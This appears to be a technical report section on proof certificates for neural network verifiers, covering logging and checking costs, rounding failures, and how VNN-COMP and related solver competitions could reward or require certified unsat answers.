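| Reading the network and specification | Verifier | Activation patterns: checker. Marabou: Marabou | Marabou |
| Building the constraints | Verifier | Activation patterns: checker. Marabou: Marabou | Marabou |
| Searching and splitting | Verifier | Nothing | Nothing |
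| Arithmetic | Verifier's rounding, often on a GPU | Checker's or Gurobi's rounding | Library for exact numbers |
| Checker's code | No checker | All of it | Reading the certificate, any lemma rules, and Imandra itself |
| Compiler and hardware | Compilers, GPU software, GPU and processor | Compiler and processor | Compiler and processor |

Having any checker at all helps most, because the search, which contains most of a verifier's complicated code, no longer has to be trusted. Verifying the checker also removes rounding errors and most of the checker's code from what must be trusted. But the first three rows of the table depend more on the certificate's design than on whether the checker is verified. In those rows, an activation pattern checker that reads the ONNX file itself leaves less to trust than the Imandra checker does, although it relies on Gurobi in a later row.

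### True answers with failing certificates

Rounding can also make a checker reject the certificate for a true unsat answer. In the Marabou tests, the 77 failed leaves affected 16 of the 113 proofs. A single failed leaf invalidates a certificate, so a rule that accepted only complete certificates would have rejected 14% of Marabou's correct unsat answers.

Isac and colleagues passed the failed leaves to cvc5, which is a practical repair but adds a large solver to the trusted computing base for those leaves. An exact checker would avoid that if the recorded weights are good enough and the failures came only from errors in the C++ checker's addition. In 2023 the Imandra team planned to look for certificates that the C++ checker rejects and theirs accepts, but in their later test both checkers accepted every certificate. Isac and colleagues suspected that the recorded weights don't produce a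 contradiction. If so, an exact checker would reject the certificates too.

In that case the verifier has to supply better evidence. When a certificate fails, the Imandra checker can report which part of the tree caused it, so a verifier could redo just that case, either by recomputing the weights more precisely or by splitting again. Gokavarapu's exact fractions could also work, if converting a solver's rounded weights to them turns out to be practical. The checker could also run during the search, with the verifier splitting any leaf that it rejects. An extra split usually gives tighter bounds, and so a total further below zero, but it makes the search longer and the certificate larger.

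A few cases will remain in which the property holds by less than the rounding error. An exact checker can confirm them, which is correct for a `real` query. For a `float32` query, a rejection may be a useful warning, because the network's own rounding error might exceed that margin.

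## What proof logging and checking cost

Producing a certificate slows the verifier and uses memory and disk space. Checking it takes additional time, and someone has to write the code. A format that reduces one of these burdens usually increases another.

### Slower verification

The lowest published slowdown from proof logging is an average of 5.7%, which Isac and colleagues measured in 2022 tests of Marabou on ACAS Xu. The slowdown is small because Marabou's Simplex solver already combines equations, so it only has to keep track of the weights it uses to combine them.

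However, this figure doesn't include the extra time Marabou takes without the bound-propagation components they had switched off. They did not measure that extra time, which could be much larger.

The method in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* could keep the fast components for most of the work, because it starts logging only after an unsat answer on the smaller network. As a result, the verifier solves the last network twice. The researchers expect a smaller network to give a smaller certificate, but they have not tested this.

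Logging an activation pattern tree should take a verifier very little time, because the verifier already keeps a list of its splits. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* describes the overhead as minimal, although its plots combine the time to verify, write the proof and check it.

A moderate slowdown would affect VNN-COMP scores less than these percentages suggest. Ladner and colleagues awarded no bonus for speed, so a tool that takes 20% longer loses points only on instances where it previously needed more than 83% of the time limit.

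### Memory and storage

Each of Marabou's lists of weights has one entry per equation. An ACAS Xu network has about 600 equations, two for each ReLU and one for each output. In later tests by Isac and colleagues, ACAS Xu certificates contained an average of 302,021 lists, one for each leaf and lemma. At eight bytes per weight, a certificate of that size would take nearly 1.5 gigabytes. Many of the weights are zero, so a compact format would take less space.

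The verifier has to hold the proof data in memory while it runs. With 16 gigabytes of memory and a five-hour time limit, proof-producing Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries, so logging left those queries unanswered.

Certificates get this big because they record the search, and each split replaces one case with two. If the verifier has to split on 20 neurons in every branch, the tree has about a million leaves, and the certificate's weights for an ACAS Xu network take up 5 gigabytes even without lemmas. With 30 neurons, they take up 5 terabytes. Search time grows at the same rate, so the percentage slowdown can stay low while the file becomes too large to store.

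Activation pattern trees also grow with the search, but each leaf takes far less space. The trees from α,β-CROWN had 230 leaves on average. A leaf lists the neurons on its path, using about 14 characters per neuron, so the leaves of an average tree would take tens of kilobytes. A tree with 10,000 leaves, about the largest in the tests, would probably need only a few megabytes.

### Removing unneeded lemmas

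Most of the lemmas in a Marabou certificate are unnecessary. Isac and colleagues wrote a program to remove them, which also looks for lemmas that a leaf uses but doesn't need.

Marabou's checker accepts a leaf if the largest possible value of its combined equation is below zero. In one example, the value is −2. One lemma had lowered a variable's upper bound from 1 to 0. Without it, the value would be −1, which is still a contradiction, so the leaf doesn't need the lemma.

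When a leaf uses several lemmas, the program sorts them by how much each contributes, then drops them one at a time, starting with the one that contributes least, as long as the leaf still gives a contradiction. Isac and colleagues prove that this leaves the fewest possible lemmas for that leaf.

Using the fewest lemmas for each leaf doesn't always produce the smallest certificate, because leaves can share lemmas. Suppose a leaf has a value of −1 and uses two lemmas that contribute 0.5 and 0.6. The program can drop only one, and would normally drop the one that contributes less. But if another leaf needs that lemma, it has to stay in the certificate, so dropping the other saves more. The program therefore considers dropping only lemmas that nothing else uses yet. A second version also first tries to drop the lemmas that depend on the most others, since this may make several more unnecessary.

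The researchers tested the program on six benchmarks, using a single CPU. They allowed 16 gigabytes of memory and five hours for ACAS Xu and the CORA image classifiers, and 2 gigabytes and 2.5 hours for the smaller networks. The table shows averages before and after minimisation with the second version.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Lists of weights | Verification (seconds) | Checking (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
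| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 → 53,145 | 266 → 288 | 66.4 → 8.2 |
| CERSYVE (control systems) | 65–198 | 163,592 → 51,493 | 87 → 105 | 13.8 → 2.8 |
| CORA | 1,750 | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,278 → 1,406 | 1,633 → 365 |
| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 112 | 55,343 → 34,847 | 60.9 → 60.0 | 2.7 → 1.9 |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.55 → 0.59 | 0.32 → 0.11 |
| SafeNLP | 128 | 55,067 → 10,063 | 14.7 → 15.9 | 5.9 → 1.0 |

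In Isac and colleagues' summary of these results, proofs are 37–82% smaller, checking takes 30–88% less time, and verification takes 7–20% longer. The last range excludes MaxLeaky, where verification became slightly faster.

All these percentages are relative to a version of Marabou that already logs proofs. On ACAS Xu, minimisation added 8.4% to the verification time. Combined with the 5.7% from 2022, this would make Marabou about 15% slower than it is without logging, although the two figures come from different versions of the tool. The size reduction is in the number of weight lists, not in bytes. The averages cover only the queries that every version solved, so they exclude those where the original ran out of memory.

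The simplest version, which removes only the lemmas that no leaf uses, did best in some respects. It never ran out of memory on ACAS Xu, and it raised unsat answers there from 82 to 107, compared with 96 for the version in the table. On CORA, verification and checking together took 2,911 seconds without minimisation, 1,771 with the version in the table and 1,719 with the simplest version.

Dropping lemmas that a leaf does use also leaves less room for rounding error. A leaf whose value is −2 can tolerate a large error, but after minimisation the value may be only just below zero. The published pseudocode would drop a lemma even if that left the value at exactly zero, which is no longer a contradiction. The researchers tested with Marabou's own checker, which rounds its arithmetic, so their results don't show how many minimised certificates an exact checker would reject.

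### Checking time

In the 2022 tests, checking was faster than solving. Isac and colleagues put the difference at "a factor of 66.5%", which could mean that checking took one-third or two-thirds of the solving time. In later tests on CORA, checking took 28% longer than verification before minimisation, but only about a quarter as long as verification afterwards.

A formally verified checker is much slower. Desmartin and colleagues also timed each program when they tested their Imandra checker:

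| Average time (seconds) | Collision avoidance, 137 ReLUs | Robot navigation, 32 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou solves the query | 5.40 | 5.62 |
| C++ checker | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 | 26.72 |

The Imandra checker took nearly five times as long as Marabou needed to solve the queries, and between about 900 and 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues suspect the checker is slow because it uses exact arithmetic and simple lists, which are easy to reason about but slow to search. More efficient data structures could help, especially because most of the numbers are zeros. The averages exclude 50 of the 506 certificates because they were too large to include in the test.

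The activation pattern checker does more work because it has to find the contradiction at each leaf. The tests used 400 local robustness problems, all of them unsat. The verifier and checker together had 1,000 seconds per problem on a machine with 64 processor cores and a GPU. NeuralSAT and the activation pattern checker finished 363 problems, compared with 70 for Marabou and its checker. Marabou itself solves far fewer of these problems than NeuralSAT does, so the gap doesn't show that Marabou's checker is slow.

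The activation pattern checker looks for neurons that never change state so that it doesn't have to search over them. It also skips leaves whose parent it can close. Together, these increased the number of problems it finished by 46%. It confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of the certificates it received, depending on the verifier and its settings. If a competition had used the same limits, a verifier would have lost credit for up to 6.3% of its unsat answers only because the checker didn't finish.

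### Engineering effort

No published figure shows how many working hours certificates require, but the state of the tools gives some idea. In 2025, three years after Marabou's first proofs, Isac and colleagues still listed support for abstract interpretation, which includes bound propagation, as a future step. They call this step inherently more complex because the certificate has to justify the straight lines that replace each curved or bent function.

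Activation pattern trees need much less work, because the verifier only has to record its splits and Gurobi does the hard part of the checking. SAT developers had even less to do, since they could add RUP proofs with about ten lines of code and didn't have to handle rounding.

### Why GPU verifiers may cost more

Almost all the percentages above come from Marabou running on a CPU. If logging adds 15 seconds to a 266-second run, the overhead is less than 6%. A GPU verifier might settle the same query in five seconds, and the same 15 seconds of logging would then quadruple the running time.

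Moving the data could also be a bottleneck. A network with 10,000 ReLUs has about 20,000 equations, so a full list of weights for one case takes 160 kilobytes. If a GPU verifier closed a million cases within a 100-second limit, it would have to write 1.6 gigabytes per second. It would also have to calculate the weights, because bound propagation doesn't produce them in the form that Marabou's checker uses.

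The tests also cover a narrow range of networks. For the minimisation tests, Isac and colleagues used all the VNN-COMP benchmarks on which proof-producing Marabou scaled reasonably well, which were only four. One was SafeNLP, where their best version solved 818 of the 1,080 instances with a limit of 2.5 hours per instance. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 with a limit of 20 seconds per instance. Both ran on GPUs with far more memory, so logging explains only part of this gap, but a competition with a certificate rule would have to choose between these two kinds of tool.

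Tests of activation pattern trees provide the only evidence on proof logging and checking for GPU verifiers, and the results are encouraging for networks with a few thousand neurons. The largest network tested had 1.7 million parameters, while VGG-16, an image classifier in VNN-COMP's benchmarks, has about 138 million. Checking a proof for VGG-16 would require solving optimisation problems with millions of neurons, and nobody has shown that this can be done within practical limits.

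### What checking would cost VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP caps each benchmark at six hours of running time, and the 2026 benchmarks allowed 147.5 hours per tool in total. If the checker gets $r$ times the solving limit for each instance, checking can take up to $147.5r$ hours per tool. A reasonable range for $r$ is 1 to 9, since the SAT Competition has allowed up to nine times the solving limit for checking.

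The 1,000-second budget in the activation pattern tests also suggests the upper value. With a solving limit of 100 seconds, as on the CIFAR-100 networks, 900 seconds would remain for checking, giving exactly $r = 9$.

| | Hours per tool | Hours for 13 tools | Cost at \$3 per machine-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving | 147.5 | 1,917.5 | \$5,750 |
| Checking, $r = 1$ | 147.5 | 1,917.5 | \$5,750 |
| Checking, $r = 9$ | 1,327.5 | 17,257.5 | \$51,800 |

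The price is an assumption. The hours are upper limits because tools often finish early, some enter only a few benchmarks, and only unsat answers need checking. α,β-CROWN returned unsat on 59% of the main track's instances, so even the strongest tool would probably use less than two-thirds of its allowance. The organisers could also run the checker on cheaper machines without GPUs.

Still, the organisers already say that running every entry on rented machines is expensive, and they have published their evaluation platform partly so that teams can test on their own servers. A certificate rule would at most double the bill at $r = 1$, but could make it ten times as large at $r = 9$. Checking would also have to fit the schedule. In 2026, teams submitted their tools by mid-July and the organisers presented the results on 24 July. One machine would need up to 55 days to check one tool at $r =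 9$, so the organisers would have to spread the certificates over many machines, which is easy because each certificate is independent of the others.

Storage depends almost entirely on the format. The table shows the space needed for α,β-CROWN's 1,982 unsat answers on the main track for three assumed certificate sizes. The two larger sizes come from the ACAS Xu and CORA certificates, with every weight stored in full.

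| Format | Assumed size per certificate | Total for 1,982 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Activation pattern tree | 1 MB | 2 GB |
| Marabou's proofs, minimised | 300 MB | 0.6 TB |
| Marabou's proofs, not minimised | 1.4 GB | 2.8 TB |

The organisers would need this much space only if they kept all the certificates. If they deleted each one after checking it, they would need room only for those in progress. The sizes are also too low for Marabou's format, because most networks in the competition are much larger than those in the tests.

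### Who pays

The developers of a verifier do the engineering work for proof logging, and they lose points when logging makes their tool run out of time or memory. With Marabou's format, they bear the largest share of the total burden. With activation pattern trees, they have little to do, and whoever runs the checker does most of the work.

In a competition, the organisers pay for the machine time and any storage needed to check certificates, and they need a Gurobi licence if they use the activation pattern checker. They also have to maintain the checker and deal with complaints from entrants whose certificates it rejects.

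Only readers who want to check a result themselves need to download and check its proofs. The certified accuracy in the CIFAR-10 example depends on 6,604 unsat answers. At the sizes in the table, a reader would have to download about 7 gigabytes of activation pattern trees or 9 terabytes of unminimised Marabou proofs. The trees are easy to download, but if each one took 15 minutes to check on a 64-core machine, confirming the certified accuracy would take 69 days.

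## Tool builders' incentives and the design of a competition rule

Much of the work of producing certificates falls to the people who build verifiers, and VNN-COMP's scoring gives them no reason to do it. A verifier earns 10 points for an unsat answer with or without a certificate, and loses 150 points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

### The value of an unproved answer

Let $p$ be the chance that an unsat answer incurs the penalty. On average, the answer is then worth

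$$10(1-p) - 150p = 10 - 160p$$

points, which is positive whenever $p$ is below 10/160, or 6.25%. A developer who cared only about points would therefore return unsat instead of unknown whenever the risk of a penalty was lower than that. The chance that the answer is false can be much higher, because a false answer costs nothing until somebody refutes it. If rival tools find counterexamples to only a quarter of the false properties, unsat pays off as long as it has less than a 25% chance of being false.

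The 6.25% threshold applies before VNN-COMP converts points into benchmark scores, and the conversion makes guessing more attractive. A negative total on a benchmark counts as 0, so a tool can't lose more than it has earned there. Suppose a tool has proved four properties, for 40 points, and considers returning unsat on ten more that it couldn't prove. If all ten answers stand, it has 140 points. A single penalty would take its total to −20, which counts as 0. Guessing raises its expected score if the chance that all ten stand is more than 40/140, or 29%, so each answer could carry nearly a 12% risk of a penalty. A tool with no points on the benchmark can't lower its score by guessing.

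A program that printed "unsat" for every instance would have scored at least 400 points in 2026, because no tool found a counterexample on four of the main-track benchmarks. SobolBox, in twelfth place, scored 450.8.

Nobody entered such a program, and a false proof would embarrass most research groups more than a low score. The scoring is more likely to influence small decisions, such as whether to use faster 32-bit arithmetic or include an optimisation finished just before the deadline. But unproved answers can still raise a score. SobolBox's sampling earned 2,040 points for unsat answers before conversion and lost only 300.

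### How a certificate rule changes the payoff

Suppose the organisers gave points for an unsat answer only if their checker accepted a certificate, and kept the penalty for answers that a rival refutes. If the checker is sound, the payoffs are:

| Unsat answer | Today | With the certificate rule |
|---|---|---|
| True, with an accepted certificate | 10 | 10 |
| True, without an accepted certificate | 10 | 0 |
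| False, and no tool finds a counterexample | 10 | 0 |
| False, and a tool finds a counterexample | −150 | −150 |

If a competition gives points only for answers with valid certificates, an unproved answer earns nothing, so a developer should return "unknown" instead. The rule also denies points to true answers whose certificates fail. How much this matters depends on whether the tool loses only the 10 points for a correct answer or also receives a penalty.

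If a failed certificate lost a tool 150 points, the checker would have to accept 93.75% of the tool's certificates for it to break even. The activation pattern checker's lowest acceptance rate in its developers' tests was 93.7%. At that rate, a verifier that never made a mistake would earn almost nothing for its unsat answers. Marabou would lose an average of 12.7 points per true unsat answer if 16 of its 113 certificates failed, as in the 2022 tests.

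The SAT Competition can reasonably disqualify solvers for incorrect proofs because SAT proofs involve no rounding. A rule for neural network verifiers should count a failed certificate as an unknown answer, at least until developers can reliably produce certificates that pass a check in exact arithmetic.

### What the SAT rule did to solver builders

Opponents of compulsory proofs worry that developers will abandon good techniques because they can't log them. Anders and colleagues say that DRAT, the SAT Competition's long-standing proof format, doesn't efficiently capture cardinality reasoning, Gaussian elimination or symmetry breaking.

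Cardinality reasoning handles statements such as "at least 10 of these 20 variables are true". This is a single linear inequality, but expressing it over the same variables takes 167,960 clauses, one for each set of 11 variables, unless the solver introduces extra variables. Symmetry breaking uses the fact that some formulas stay the same when two variables swap places. The solver adds clauses that exclude one of each pair of assignments that differ only by the swap. These clauses don't follow from the formula, so the proof has to show that adding them can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Biere (2022), in *Trusting SAT Solvers / Proofs*, notes that DRAT can express symmetry breaking, so the difficulty is mainly the length of the proof.

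The evidence that the rule discouraged such techniques is indirect. The No-Limits track, which didn't require proofs, suggests that some developers would otherwise have had to disable them or not enter. However, the effect doesn't appear to have been permanent. BreakIDGlucose, which used symmetry breaking, won a track without proofs in 2013. In 2026, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a solver combining the symmetry-breaking tool Satsuma with the solver Kissat won the main track, where proofs are compulsory.

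Richer proof formats explain part of this recovery. The best measurements come from the Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026), a related contest for problems written as linear inequalities over true-or-false variables. It ran several solvers on the same problems with and without proof logging, and checked the proofs with VeriPB and its verified backend CakePB. The solver must determine whether a solution exists in decision problems and find the best one in optimisation problems. The last column counts an unsat or optimality answer only if the checkers accepted its proof.

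| Solver | Problems | Solved without logging | Solved with logging | Solved and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoundingSat with Satsuma | 492 decision | 393 | 392 | 387 |
| Exact | 492 decision | 359 | 362 | 356 |
| Sat4j (resolution) | 492 decision | 258 | 258 | 258 |
| RoundingSat | 585 optimisation | 321 | 318 | 317 |
| Exact | 585 optimisation | 311 | 297 | 262 |
| HitPBO | 585 optimisation | 308 | 248 | 234 |

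On decision problems, logging made no more difference than chance would. The first row includes symmetry breaking, so VeriPB lets a solver keep that technique with almost no loss of performance. The losses were larger on optimisation problems, where Exact lost 14 to logging and another 35 because the checkers didn't confirm its answers. The proof-logging version of HitPBO solved 60 fewer problems, probably too many to be explained by the time spent writing files. Its developers may have had to do without techniques they couldn't yet log, but the results alone can't confirm this.

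Tracks that don't require proofs let developers avoid the rule, and some do. Mallob, the leading parallel SAT solver, has a Quick version that doesn't check proofs and a Safe version that checks its reasoning while it runs. Codel (2026) explains that the SAT Competition allowed only one entry per team in the cloud track, which runs solvers on 800 processor cores, so Mallob's team entered Quick and Safe did not officially compete. In the parallel track, where the team could enter both, Quick came first, solving 300 problems, and Safe did significantly worse. The two versions also used different underlying solvers, so proof checking doesn't account for the whole gap.

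Parallel solvers may not need this exemption much longer. SAtRes, which develops Mallob, also presented PalRUP, a format that lets solvers produce and check proofs in parallel even when their threads share learned clauses.

Proofs also help developers find bugs. Biere describes checking them in regression tests, which developers run after each change to the program. If a proof fails, a method called delta debugging can automatically shrink the input formula while still triggering the bug. Biere recommends checking proofs forwards when debugging, because a backward checker skips steps that the conclusion doesn't use, and those may contain the bug. The same approach would suit neural network verifiers, since a failed Farkas check points to a particular leaf, whereas a lost competition point shows only that something went wrong.

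He also mentions that compulsory proofs benefit the competition itself by stopping solvers from taking unsound "short-cuts". This matters most to developers who don't take them, who would otherwise compete against tools that may be faster only because they are less careful.

### The field that would have to comply

Ten of the thirteen tools in VNN-COMP 2026 ran on machines with GPUs, including the top eight. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright use the commercial solver Gurobi for some of their work. CORA and NNV need MATLAB, also a commercial product. PyRAT is closed source, although its developers offer a free academic licence. The SAT Competition requires entrants to make their source code available for research, so it would not accept PyRAT on these terms.

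Certificates would be particularly useful for tools that are closed-source or depend on commercial software. A reader without a MATLAB licence can't rerun CORA, and a reader without access to PyRAT's code can't look for bugs in it. Both readers could check a certificate. If the checker used exact fractions instead of Gurobi, they could do so without buying anything.

Only two of the thirteen tools, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, have a published way to produce certificates for their own search, and both use the activation pattern trees that NeuralSAT's team designed. CORA's developers co-wrote the work on proofs about smaller networks, but that method relies on Marabou, which wasn't among the ranked tools in 2025 or 2026. None of the thirteen teams mentions proof output in its 2026 tool description.

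NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN returned 3,621 of the roughly 13,200 unsat answers on the main track, or 27%. The other tools vary in how easily they could follow:

| Main method | Tools | What a certificate would need |
|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation with neuron splits | Vibecheck, Bright | Logging the splits, as NeuralSAT does |
| Zonotopes or star sets (geometric descriptions of all possible outputs) | PyRAT, CORA, NNV, n2v, nnenum | Logging neuron splits, plus a format for input splits |
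| Bound propagation with input splits | Agate | A format for input splits |
| Bound propagation without splits | SuperSimple | Nothing to log, so the checker does all the work |
| Abstract execution with branch and bound | ACT | Logging whichever splits it makes |
| Sampling | SobolBox | Impossible, because there is no proof |

The networks are a bigger obstacle than the tools. Going by the layer types that Ladner and colleagues list, the activation pattern checker supports only about ten of the 24 main-track benchmarks, which contain 2,090 of the 3,373 instances. SafeNLP accounts for more than half of those 2,090, and some of the other supported benchmarks have networks much larger than any the checker's developers tested. The unsupported benchmarks include residual networks, sigmoids and vision transformers. If the organisers refused points for all uncertified unsat answers in 2027, tools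 could earn few points on more than half of the benchmarks except by finding counterexamples.

### Rules in other competitions

SV-COMP, the Competition on Software Verification, has the closest equivalent to such a rule. Its entrants analyse C and Java programs and return *true* if a program has a stated property or *false* if it doesn't. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček) describes the 2026 edition. A correct proof earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32, so answering *true* breaks even when the risk of being wrong is 2/34, or 5.9%, which is close to the figure for VNN-COMP.

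Every SV-COMP task comes with a known answer, so the organisers can detect and penalise any false claim. They still require a verifier to supply a witness, a file that may state, for example, facts that hold every time the program reaches a certain line. Another program, a validator, uses the witness to repeat the proof. If no validator confirms the witness, the verifier gets no points, even if its answer matches the known one. This rule denies points to lucky guesses, which the organisers couldn't detect by checking answers alone. Known answers therefore wouldn't replace certificates in VNN-COMP.

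SV-COMP exempts problems that its witness formats can't yet handle, such as proofs that a program uses memory safely. In a few other categories, including termination and concurrent programs, validators run in what the organisers call demo mode, where their verdicts don't affect the score. The organisers also accept an old witness format from unmaintained tools. In 2026 they cut the time limit for validating a proof from 15 minutes, the same as the verifier's limit, to five, because they want checking a witness to be substantially easier than solving the original problem.

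The rule hasn't driven developers away. The number of verifiers with active teams rose from 27 in 2021, when the current scoring began, to 45 in 2026. Exemptions may have helped, since they let a team enter without solving the hardest logging problems.

The Pseudo-Boolean Competition lets developers decide whether their solvers write proofs. Solvers that do enter two certified tracks and also appear in the main rankings. In 2026 the certified tracks had eight solvers, compared with 47 and 57 in the corresponding main tracks. The winner of both main tracks, Local-PB, did not compete in the certified ones. The best solver that wrote proofs came fourth in the main ranking for decision problems and fifteenth in the one for optimisation. The organisers say they couldn't check every claim that a problem had no solution or that a solution was optimal, and they advise readers to treat some results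 with caution.

Even eight solvers generated more than five terabytes of proofs, of which 700 gigabytes belonged to solved problems. The rest came from runs that produced no answer, because a solver has to log its reasoning before the outcome is known. The file server couldn't keep up, so the organisers wrote a system that compressed proofs in memory. That system took up enough of each machine to cut the number of solvers running at once from 16 to 13. A neural network competition that required Marabou's large certificates would face the same problem.

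SMT solvers, which extend SAT solving to formulas about numbers, arrays and other data, also have a yearly competition. *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) sets out rules for five tracks, none of which requires proofs. One track checks the solutions that solvers give for satisfiable formulas. In another, solvers must name a subset of the formula's conditions that contradict each other, which helps users find the cause of the contradiction but doesn't prove that it exists.

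| Competition in 2026 | Who has to supply evidence for unsat or *true* | Result without it | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Competition, main track | Every solver | No points, and disqualification for an incorrect proof | 41 solvers in 2018, 56 in 2020 |
| SV-COMP | Every verifier, where a supported witness format exists | No points | 27 active verifiers in 2021, 45 in 2026 |
| Pseudo-Boolean Competition | Volunteers | Ranking in the main tracks only | 8 certified solvers, against 47 and 57 |
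| SMT-COMP | Nobody | No effect | No proof track |

These numbers don't isolate the effect of the rules, since fields grow and shrink for many reasons. But they suggest that a field can require evidence and stay healthy if the format is easy to produce, and that most developers don't supply evidence when it's optional.

### Options for VNN-COMP

Ladner and colleagues write in their ideas for future competitions that "a longer term goal is to require solvers to produce UNSAT proofs". They tie this goal to the growth of research on certificates and set no date. Three of the nine have co-written papers on certificates, and six belong to teams that entered tools in 2026, so they know both the promise of the idea and the work it would create.

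A separate certified track would be the least disruptive option. Nobody would have to leave the competition or give up a technique, and if the same tools also ran in the main track, the results would show how much performance they lost to logging. But the track would probably start with two entrants, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, and it would not address false answers from other tools. The SAT Competition's first proof track, in 2005, was useful mainly because it showed that the format was wrong.

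A bonus would reach more developers. Suppose each accepted certificate earned $b$ points on top of the usual 10, logging cost a tool a fraction $f$ of its unsat answers, and the checker accepted a fraction $c$ of its certificates. Logging would pay off if

$$b > \frac{10f}{(1-f)\,c}$$

If a tool lost 5% of its answers and the checker accepted 95% of its certificates, a bonus of 0.6 points per accepted certificate would make up for the lost answers. A bonus of 2 points would make up for a loss of almost 16%. Because each benchmark score is a percentage of the best tool's points, a benchmark on which nobody could write certificates would keep its full weight. The bonus would encourage tool builders to provide certificates, but it would not discourage guesses, because an unproved answer would still be worth $10 - 160p$ points.

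The third option, no points without a certificate, would remove the reward for guessing and catch every false unsat answer that the checker covers. It would also reduce participation the most. Six of the thirteen tools in 2026 weren't in the 2025 rankings that Kaulen and colleagues published. These newcomers included Agate, SuperSimple and the runner-up, Vibecheck. Some of the six would probably not have entered if they had needed certificates first. Losing them would weaken checking, because other tools' counterexamples are still the only check on networks that no certificate format covers. Tools without certificates would still earn points for counterexamples, so their builders would have some reason to keep entering.

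The effect on innovation would depend on the certificate format. Marabou's certificates would discourage developers from using new bounding techniques, because each one needs a new proof rule. Activation pattern trees wouldn't, but developers might make their tools split more than necessary to leave easier problems for the checker. A short time limit on checking, like SV-COMP's, would increase that incentive.

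Requiring certificates only for disputed answers would save work but catch almost no errors, because a counterexample already settles most disputes. Certificates would help only with borderline counterexamples, and only if the certificate format supported the network. The dangerous case is an answer that nobody disputes, such as one of ACT's 77 extra proofs on the vision transformers.

Random audits would be a better way to save money. After the competition, the organisers could randomly select a share $s$ of each tool's unsat answers and rerun the tool on them with logging on and a longer time limit. If a tool lost 150 points for each failed audit, an answer it couldn't certify would be worth $10 - 160s$ points on average, so auditing more than 6.25% of answers would make guessing a losing strategy even if no rival found a counterexample. At 10%, a guess would lose an average of 6 points.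 A true answer whose certificate had a 93.7% chance of passing would still be worth about 9 points, so honest developers would lose little. The scored run would need no logging, which would avoid most of the overhead for GPU verifiers, and the organisers would check about 200 certificates for α,β-CROWN instead of 1,982.

Audits would probably miss a single false answer, although they would have an 88% chance of detecting a bug that caused 20. A failed audit would also have to reduce a tool's overall score, because negative benchmark totals count as 0 and a tool with no other points on a benchmark would otherwise lose nothing by guessing there.

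A phased mandate could combine these options. The organisers could start with a bonus and trial audits on the ten or so benchmarks that activation pattern trees seem to cover. They could stop giving points for uncertified answers on each benchmark once tools from several teams had produced certificates for it and the checker had been able to process them. Other benchmarks would stay exempt, as in SV-COMP. This approach would help least with the networks where errors are hardest to spot, including the transformers on which Marabou gave wrong answers, so those benchmarks would need planted counterexamples in the meantime.

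Developers would need more notice than VNN-COMP usually gives. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the final rules for 1 May and the tools for 30 June. Two months is enough to adapt to a new scoring rule, but not to add logging and test it on GPUs. The proof format should also remain stable. VeriPB's developers rewrote it for 2026 and introduced a new proof format, but the Pseudo-Boolean Competition could still accept proofs in the old format because the new checkers read both.

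The organisers would also have to watch the benchmark vote. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participating teams vote for it. Under a certificate rule, teams would have a reason to vote for small ReLU networks, whose certificates take little compute, and against the larger and more varied networks that the competition is meant to make verifiable. Deciding before the vote which benchmarks need certificates wouldn't remove that incentive, but reserving some main-track places for other kinds of network would limit its effect.

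## Certificates as a condition of publishing robustness results

Competition organisers run every tool themselves, so they could also run a checker. Journals and conferences receive only a paper and sometimes code. Whether they should also require certificates depends on how many unsat answers a typical paper relies on and how many of those answers reviewers could realistically check.

### What a robustness table reports

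Many robustness results come from research on certified training, which produces networks whose robustness is easier to prove. These papers usually report each network's clean accuracy, which is the share of test images it classifies correctly, and its certified accuracy. Earlier papers computed certified accuracy with one of two verifiers, OVAL or MN-BaB, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026).

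*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the certification procedure for one set of networks. The researchers count misclassified images as uncertified, then try four methods on each remaining image in order of increasing computation, moving to the next only if the previous one fails. The first passes ranges of values through the layers, the next two use linear bounds, and the last is the full branch and bound of α,β-CROWN.

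A single percentage doesn't show which method settled each image, but the method determines what a certificate must contain. If plain ranges are enough to settle an image, a checker can repeat the calculation from the network file, so researchers don't need to publish a proof for it. Only images that needed branch and bound require a tree of cases.

Kaulen also proposed VNN-COMP's Challenging Certified Training benchmark. To choose its problems, he ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table uses the totals that Ladner and colleagues published. Its last column shows what the results would be if every image that timed out were robust.

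| Network | Certified accuracy | Unsat answers | Timeouts | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.04% | 6,604 | 658 | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 60.28% | 6,028 | 1,433 | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.49% | 3,549 | 134 | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 34.60% | 3,460 | 132 | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.81% | 2,781 | 236 | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 28.35% | 2,835 | 401 | 32.36% |

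The whole table would need 25,257 certificates, and the answers they would support all come from one verifier. The wide TinyImageNet network leads the other by only 54 images, so 55 false unsat answers on it would reverse their order.

Certificates would let readers check the reported certified accuracy, but they wouldn't make comparisons between training methods fair. Kaulen and his co-authors object that papers usually report one configuration per method, although each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Most papers also don't explain how they tuned their settings. When the researchers tuned the methods systematically, recent progress looked smaller than earlier papers had claimed. They recommend comparing methods across the whole range of trade-offs, which would require more networks, and therefore more certificates, per paper.

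### What reviewers can check now

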